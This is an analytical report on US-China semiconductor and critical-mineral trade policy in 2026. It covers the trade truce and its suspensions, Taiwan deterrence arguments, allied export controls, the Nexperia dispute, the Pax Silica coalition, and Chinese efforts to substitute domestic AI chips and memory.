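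China's suspension of its gallium ban runs until 27 January, according to MOFCOM's notice, 17 days after the other measures in the truce expire. The Straits Times wrote that the latest extension brought the gallium ban into line with the measures that expire on 10 January, and Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) cites analysts who say the dates roughly match. The gap dates from 2025, when China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 and the gallium ban until 27 November. China has since extended both suspensions by two months. If the rest of the truce lapsed on 10 January, Beijing could still wait to see Washington's next move before deciding about gallium.

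Some of these suspensions also leave the licensing requirement in place. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters may again supply the 16 American organisations but must still apply to MOFCOM, which says it will license those that meet its requirements. MOFCOM therefore continues to learn what these organisations buy.

### Why Beijing extended the gallium suspension after the chip rule

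The American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. MOFCOM said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension of its gallium export ban expire eight days later, but on 24 November MOFCOM announced that it would extend the suspension.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was waiting patiently for Washington to decide. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip restrictions went further.

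Trump had also just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month after reports about his personal conduct. The timing made the extension look like a reward, since Huang is a leading supporter of chip sales to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. MOFCOM's notice supports the first part of his view, because it is dated 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, and Beijing's working day ends before New York's begins.

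Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a new crisis. He is preparing for a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 while purges of senior officials continue.

### Deterrence, Chinese advantage or time to prepare

One reading of the truce is that each side deters the other. This fits the end of 2025, when both governments withdrew their newest measures within weeks of seeing what a full exchange would involve. Neither has brought back a measure it suspended under the truce. But deterrence did not stop Beijing from listing MP Materials in June 2026 or Washington from restricting remote access in November. It seems to cover only the measures in the bargain, while each side tests how much it can do outside them. Washington may have judged p in the inequality above to be low, and so far Beijing has not proved it wrong.

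Others think China is winning. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that China has gained an easing of the technology embargo and a more favourable American position on Taiwan, while the United States has gained nothing strategically. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step", so that it always has something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

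A list of concessions does not show how much each one was worth, though. Washington agreed to license H200 sales, but Chinese customs officers blocked the chips, so Beijing evidently did not value that concession highly. Washington also had its own reasons to allow the sales, since Nvidia and the U.S. Treasury stood to earn money from them. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed in November to buy 50 Boeing jets, but it may have needed them anyway. Some of Washington's weakness also came from U.S. courts rather than from Chinese pressure. The courts struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and Washington has said it will replace them using Section 301, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices.

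The way the two sides carried out the bargain is better evidence of a Chinese advantage. The United States suspended its subsidiary rule all at once, while China makes its purchases and supplies minerals in instalments. The best evidence against a Chinese advantage is the November rule, which restricts the supply of chips that Chinese AI companies rent abroad. Those companies rely heavily on these chips, yet Beijing accepted the restriction without receiving any public concession in return.

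On a third reading, the truce is time to prepare for the next confrontation. China issued its two new supply-chain decrees in April 2026, and the U.S. government is paying for mineral plants and stockpiles. These steps also fit the other readings, because a government that feels deterred has strong reason to reduce its vulnerability. The extension's length, two months, is more informative. Markets had expected six months or a year, according to yam News. Two months is too short for a manufacturer to plan around, let alone for anyone to build a refinery. Successive extensions could still give both sides the time they need, but companies that cannot count on the next one have a stronger motive to find other suppliers.

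Divisions within the American government make its actions hard to interpret. Treasury and the National Security Council produced the chip rule while Trump was courting Xi and helping Huang return. Members of Congress from both parties want a harder line, and one senator has introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. If Beijing thinks officials acted without Trump's full support, it has less to lose by appealing to him than by retaliating, but it may lose patience if it decides he approved. Divisions in Beijing are harder to see. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia chips that their government discouraged them from buying, but there is little public evidence that officials are arguing over whether to keep the truce.

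The record fits limited deterrence better than a clear Chinese victory. Coming decisions will test this interpretation. The U.S. Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expects to finish a Section 301 investigation into Chinese overcapacity by the end of 2026. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that any new tariffs would keep the overall rate within the level agreed with China, which would suggest that Washington still considers itself bound by the agreement. Trump and Xi are expected to discuss extending the agreement again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

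### Whether shared supply chains deter war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island as its territory. According to the popular "silicon shield" theory, a war that stopped TSMC's fabs would do more damage than either China or the United States could accept.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think this theory misidentifies which part of the supply chain deters an invasion. They argue that conquest would be pointless because TSMC depends on ASML's machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, none of which an army in Taiwan could capture. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the lithography machines remotely. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, Pham and Scholten argue, China would have a reason to invade,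 because it could capture the fabs and run them. Japan seized oil fields in South-East Asia during the Second World War for a similar reason.

Statistical evidence suggests that trade in general makes conflict less likely. Cause and effect are hard to tell apart, though, because friendly countries trade more in the first place. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study by Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner that uses the spread of air freight to separate the two. Cheaper flights helped some pairs of countries much more than others for purely geographical reasons. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometres long and the air route less than 3,000, whereas Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little.

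The researchers compared such pairs to isolate trade growth that politics had not caused. They found that doubling trade between two countries reduced the probability of militarised conflict by about 30 per cent, so a 2 per cent risk in a given year would fall to 1.4 per cent. They found a similar result using the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

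This is an average over many countries and all kinds of goods, so it does not show that a particular chokepoint would stop a particular war. It is a stronger argument against broad decoupling than against narrow controls, and CSIS itself accepts the case for targeted efforts to reduce dependence. Pham and Scholten argue that the kind of goods traded matters more than the volume. Russia sold large amounts of energy to Europe and still invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it could redirect its exports at a manageable cost.

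The political scientist Dale Copeland offers the main counter-argument, that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect their access to last. In his theory, a government that depends heavily on foreign supplies and expects to lose them may decide to fight before it grows weaker. Pham and Scholten reply that war could not restore China's access to chips, because the fabs would stop without foreign inputs.

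That answers only part of the objection. China might also gain relative to the United States by depriving it of Taiwanese chips. American companies depend on TSMC for their best processors, while U.S. rules already bar Chinese companies from buying most of them. China would still lose a great deal, because its AI companies use rented and smuggled chips, many made by TSMC. But every restriction that closes those routes leaves China with less to lose from a war. Pham and Scholten accept this point and criticise American policy for it. They also fear that if the United States could make all its own chips, it would be less willing to defend Taiwan.

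How much this matters depends on when war is most likely. Pham and Scholten consider credible the assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030. If the danger is greatest before then, controls can slow China's military use of AI while its dependence on foreign equipment still discourages an invasion. If the danger is spread over decades, controls that push China towards self-sufficiency remove a restraint that would have been useful for longer. Pham and Scholten assume the second case and acknowledge that such forecasts are difficult.

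They concede that their argument is also weaker for a blockade than for an invasion, because China could put pressure on Taiwan without trying to run its fabs. Beijing's claim to the island is also much older than TSMC, and a leader who saw unification as a matter of national survival might accept losing every advanced chip.

Pham and Scholten recommend narrower export controls that expire unless a government renews them, with clear conditions for lifting them earlier. Under the truce, the suspensions expire instead, so the controls return if nobody acts. If Copeland is right that peace depends on leaders expecting their access to last, two-month extensions give them little reason to expect it.

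## Allied and third countries in the supply chain

The United States can keep advanced chips from China only with the help of foreign companies. ASML builds its lithography machines in the Netherlands, Japanese companies supply wafers and coatings, South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes most advanced processors in Taiwan.

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide the industry into four networks: design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. They find that the United States is central only in design and accounted for 13 per cent of trade in assembled chips in 2019. Their result for equipment probably understates the American position, since three of the leading toolmakers are American.

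Control of one network can give a government control of another, as when Washington used TSMC's reliance on American tools and software to stop it from making Huawei's chips. Beaumier and Cartwright compare this with oil, drawing on work by the political scientist Emily Meierding. The United States does not dominate the oil trade, but it can use its power over international payments to keep a country's oil off the market. Russia and Venezuela responded by trying to sell oil without dollars. U.S. leverage over foreign chipmakers has the same weakness, because a manufacturer that replaced its American tools and software would escape many U.S. rules.

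### How Washington obtains cooperation

American officials often combine a threat with an exemption. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad. It exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. Companies in the exempt countries are subject to their own governments' export controls. The exemption gives those governments a reason to keep their controls similar to Washington's, because BIS could withdraw it.

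South Korea is also exposed through its companies' factories in China, where Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips with American equipment. Until the end of 2025, a standing authorisation allowed them to bring in this equipment. BIS then replaced it with annual approvals.

Tariffs add pressure from outside the chip industry. The Institute of Geoeconomics describes them as a way to attract foreign investment, and Japan has pledged to invest roughly $550 billion. Some of the money will pay for American production tied to wafer-cutting saws and advanced chip materials. If Japanese companies move enough of this production to the United States, Japan will lose some of the bargaining power it gets from having it at home.

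### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Negotiations have been harder over DUV machines, which Chinese fabs use for both ordinary and fairly advanced chips. After talks with Washington, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's more capable immersion DUV machines, which print finer features by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Neither government named China in its rules.

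Washington wanted to go further, and in October 2023 it used its own rules to restrict sales of two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing in September 2024 and added more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. ASML now applies to The Hague for licenses to export these machines, so the Netherlands has regained authority over its exports by adopting much of the American policy.

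Both allies have been more reluctant to restrict maintenance than sales of new machines, although American officials pressed them to restrict maintenance in 2024. A ban on new machines limits how fast Chinese fabs can grow, but a ban on spare parts and repairs would gradually disable the machines they already have. It would also cost the suppliers more and give Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate.

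The Netherlands controls a near-perfect chokepoint in the supply chain but has little influence of its own. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that Europe has less bargaining power because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy, and that a fragmented Europe suits American interests.

### Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government discovered how much damage a dispute over cheap chips could do. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned since 2019 by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes and transistors that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Nexperia's European fabs make wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, China, turns most of them into finished chips. That plant accounted for about 70 per cent of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

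Washington put Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, on the Entity List in December 2024. Dutch court documents show that American officials warned in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to win an exemption from the coming rule on subsidiaries. On 30 September, as that rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a previously unused 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared the company was moving technology and production out of Europe, and the government denied acting under American pressure. In early October, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

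Beijing responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers had many potential suppliers but could not approve replacement parts quickly. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. Later that month, Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant in a dispute over payment, so the plant faced limits on both its exports and its wafer supply.

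The truce between Trump and Xi eased the shortage. China began exempting chips for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company.

Nexperia has since come close to splitting in two. Its Chinese arm began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and had largely rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026, Yicai Global reports. The head office regards this as an attempt to create a competitor. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion in damages, and a Dutch court has granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech rejects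 the claim. Wingtech has its own case in Guangdong, which it valued at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Its shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value during the year (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed doing so (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials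 to sound out investors* (2026)).

Dutch law gave the Dutch government control of the company's shares and head office, while the Chinese government controlled the factory, which mattered more in the short run. The Dutch intervention may have kept technology in Europe, but it also gave the company's Chinese arm a reason to learn to work without European wafers.

### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to combine its separate bargains with allies into a coalition. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom as the first partners. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), India joined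 in February, after Indian commentators worried that it was missing a chance to shape chip supply chains.

The coalition grew most in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU's signature, and *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands among the new members. The coalition had 24 members by the end of the month, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS.

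A smaller group went further on 15 November, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration commits them to protect sensitive technologies, such as manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and data networks. The declaration also proposes five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) says the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC respectively, did not sign.

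Pax Silica has added members faster than it has spent money. The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had paid out. In August the department invited bids, with up to $50 million available, for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence of an award by mid-November.

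The Panama project, if built, would combine customs declarations, shipping records and cargo manifests, use AI to identify suspicious shipments, and speed approved companies through. The rules on access to these data are unsettled, and they matter because anyone who could see the data would gain a panopticon effect over a major trade route.

The initiative also has opponents. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicts higher costs and slower innovation. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica industrial hub the size of 3,000 football fields.

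### Malaysia and Singapore after the November rule

Singapore is subject to American controls despite its membership. The day after the country signed the San Francisco Declaration, the United States issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore and four other countries (Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

Malaysia would put a great deal of investment at risk by siding with either the United States or China. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each contributed around RM38 billion.

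Lenders reacted before the rule took effect. Banking executives said that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never materialise. Some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for Chinese customers who had not yet arrived. Data centres with a broader mix of customers are less exposed.

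The Malaysian government has mostly complied. It first considered a law for monitoring chips in data centres (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)) and asked Washington what the rule required (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). It also told operators to obey the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

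After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve them. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the state of Johor (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim sounded more defiant on 1 December, but he was talking about chips made in Malaysian factories. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule restricts the supply of AI chips to data centres, so his refusal protects Chinese investment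 in manufacturing without challenging the restriction on Chinese customers of Malaysian data centres.

Five days later, Anwar said that Malaysia was still negotiating and that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position and has begun working on one with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). A common position would make it harder for Washington to offer one country better terms than its neighbours. Meanwhile, Singapore has been helping American investigators with the Megaspeed case.

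### The Gulf states

Washington treated the UAE much better, making it easier in July 2026 to export Nvidia chips and military equipment there. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to revenue for American companies. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. Singapore and the UAE both belong to Pax Silica, so a country's wider usefulness to Washington and its smuggling record seem to matter more than membership.

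The Gulf states still use Chinese technology. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and telecommunications networks in the region over nearly a decade, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Some Gulf AI companies have turned to American partners to get chips, but the Chinese systems still operate, and cheap open-weight models from China give customers another reason to keep using both countries' technology.

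Gulf companies may benefit from the November rule. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give them an edge. Their gains would have to come mainly from customers outside China, because the limit on serving Chinese companies also applies in the Gulf.

### What a middle power can do

Malaysia and the Gulf states are hedging by doing business with both the United States and China so that neither can dictate terms. Hedging works as long as both countries tolerate it, and the November rule has made it riskier for data centres.

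Diversifying is safer but slower, and it helps only where another supplier exists. Japan spent more than a decade reducing China's share of its rare-earth supply and was still vulnerable in 2026. Fabs cannot diversify their supply of EUV machines because only one company makes them.

A country can also try to make itself indispensable, as Japan aims to do. The Institute of Geoeconomics calls this aim "strategic indispensability". Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 supports supply chains and critical technologies. A plant in Kumamoto already makes chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, and a second is due to make chips close to 3 nanometres. Rapidus has made prototypes of more advanced chips and is working with its first customers.

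The Institute of Geoeconomics identifies two gaps in this plan besides the difficulty of achieving good yields. Wafers from Japanese fabs must still go abroad for packaging, so Japan would depend on other countries even if every fab succeeded. Japan also has few products that need 2-nanometre chips, and Rapidus cannot count on customers such as Nvidia and Apple, which keep TSMC's fabs busy.

A successful Rapidus would be more useful to Japan as insurance than as leverage. It would improve Japan's alternatives if fighting or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan, but it would not make Japan indispensable, because TSMC's customers could do without Rapidus.

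Japan's existing strength in materials gives it more leverage, but using that leverage can drive customers away. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their fabs running, and the South Korean government funded domestic substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, one of its best customers had a lasting reason to buy elsewhere.

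## How restrictions drive each side to build substitutes

An export restriction helps the restricted product's competitors. If Washington keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China, Chinese data centres will pay more for Huawei's. If Beijing withholds gallium, a refinery in Australia becomes a better investment. The targeted country's government usually adds subsidies and steers domestic buyers towards domestic suppliers. Larger orders let those suppliers spread their fixed costs and improve with practice, and the restriction gradually becomes less effective.

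Efforts to build substitutes can fail at any step. Subsidies can pay for factories that never work, and buyers can refuse an inferior product. A manufacturer with plenty of money and customers may still lack a machine or material it has to import.

### A protected market for Chinese chips

China subsidised its chip industry well before the United States restricted it. Its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. In 2024, after Washington extended its chip controls to the whole country, the fund raised another 344 billion, or about $47 billion. The controls therefore strengthened an existing policy, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase they caused.

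Investment did not always produce chips. Wuhan Hongxin planned to invest 128 billion yuan but had collapsed by early 2021 without making any chips commercially. Abdullah and colleagues review studies that cite fragmented research, weak intellectual property protection and too little basic science as other obstacles.

Chinese chipmakers also needed customers, because a chipmaker learns from its users, and most users preferred Nvidia. American controls reduced competition from Nvidia, and Beijing reduced it further. It banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* cites a report that leading Chinese technology companies had been ordered to stop buying from Nvidia. Companies now need approval even for imports that American rules allow, according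 to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). Domestic suppliers grew quickly in this market. Fortune (2025) reported that Cambricon's revenue rose 4,300 per cent from a very low base.

Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share differ widely:

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
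| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | 8% | 50% |

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports the Bernstein and Huang figures. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the most recent figures, from IDC, which count chips rather than revenue. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000.

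It isn't clear which chips Nvidia shipped. As of April, it had earned nothing from selling the H200 in China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say whether it had counted the B200 and B300. U.S. rules bar both from China, so if IDC did count them, part of Nvidia's share consists of smuggled chips and its legal share is lower. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that the company admits Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

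By IDC's numbers, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by less than 272,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost. Smaller Chinese suppliers such as Alibaba's T-Head made up some of the rest. An industry analyst told ABC News that demand still exceeds supply, so Chinese chipmakers are now short of production capacity rather than customers.

Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic companies will supply 86 per cent of a $67 billion Chinese market by 2030. If that happens, Chinese chips will have replaced foreign ones at home, but they may still not be as good, since the Chinese government is keeping the better foreign chips out.

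### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI, but some analysts consider it roughly comparable to the H200. Both assessments can be right because the H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but has faster memory. The H200 moves 4.8 terabytes a second between processor and memory, and the better version of the Ascend 950 moves 4. Nvidia's newer B300 performs nearly seven times as much low-precision arithmetic as the Ascend 950.

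A comparison of the two companies' output has to combine the number of chips with the power of each:

Computing power produced = number of chips × average power per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. On average, each has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average 3.9 H100s each, for a total of 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

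High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch AI added up the memory available from each source to estimate the number of chips:

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
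| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Huawei worked around the shortage by giving its 950PR chip slower memory and using the chip for the stage of query processing that needs the most calculation and the least data transfer.

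The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could produce almost as much computing power in 2028 as a million Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's disadvantage would come less from a shortage of memory and more from getting less computing power out of each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory gap falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve. The combined gap is still about 100 times, and more memory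 alone will not close it.

Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China builds far more memory capacity than analysts expect, and Huawei produces the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

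According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), Huawei now plans to release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters earlier than scheduled, although it admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand. The Straits Times expects the 960 to trail Nvidia's best chips when it goes on sale in 2027 (*Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

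Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. One system connects 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and another, due in late 2026, will connect 8,192. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips in a system this large a fast connection, so performance depends on keeping related work on nearby chips. Using more chips also takes more electricity, which is less of a problem in China than in many countries. Immature software wastes some of the hardware's capacity. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, then went back to Nvidia's chips.

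### The limits of Chinese chipmaking tools

SMIC, which manufactures most of Huawei's newer processors, has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process reaches only 137 million. Huawei must therefore use larger pieces of silicon, or put more of them in each package, to double performance with each generation as planned.

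Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the piece. SMIC does not publish D for these chips. If it were 0.2, a piece of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the 910C, would work 26 per cent of the time. A piece of 400 square millimetres would work 45 per cent of the time. Huawei switched to roughly the smaller size for the 950, probably for this reason. Epoch AI notes that TSMC had made many of the larger pieces, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

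China is trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools the same way it replaced foreign chips. Officials reportedly told chipmakers in 2025 to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new production line. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that local toolmakers are gaining market share and that the controls have made the effort more urgent and unified. A domestic EUV machine is much harder to build, and Epoch AI does not expect one to be ready for production until after 2030.

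Huawei's alternative, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack layers of transistors. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack layers made with a far denser process.

American leverage over China has weakened for finished AI chips but remains strong for the machines and memory needed to make them. Threatening to withhold the H200 has little effect because the Chinese government already blocks it. A ban on maintaining foreign chipmaking tools would do much more harm because Chinese fabs still depend on those tools.

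### American subsidies, shareholdings and price guarantees

The United States has followed a similar course. The CHIPS Act provides over $50 billion, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are building new American plants, as Pham and Scholten note. TSMC's plant in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. It produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona in 2028. Until packaging and memory production catch up, American fabs offer only partial protection against a crisis in Taiwan.

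The Trump administration has also taken shares in companies in return for aid. In August 2025, it bought about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants the government had mostly already promised. Taxpayers will gain if Intel recovers, but the deal added little new money and brought no new customers to Intel's foundry business, which had struggled to attract them. It also gave the government a financial interest in a company whose exports it regulates.

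Minerals pose a different problem, because a new producer must survive Chinese price cuts. To address this, the Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in MP Materials for a stake that could reach about 15 per cent. It also promised to buy the entire output of a new magnet factory for ten years and guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth material in magnets.

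When the market price falls below such a price floor, the government pays the difference. At a market price of $60, it would pay $50 a kilogram, or $250 million a year on 5,000 tonnes. Chinese producers could still push the price down, but the American government would bear the cost and MP Materials would stay in business. The guarantee protects only that company, though, so other producers must find their own support.

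The Pentagon is also creating its own captive market for non-Chinese magnets. From January 2027, its contractors may not use magnets that had any stage of their production, from mining onward, in China. In February 2026, the administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile for the wider economy. A stockpile offers protection sooner than building a refinery does, but only until it is used up.

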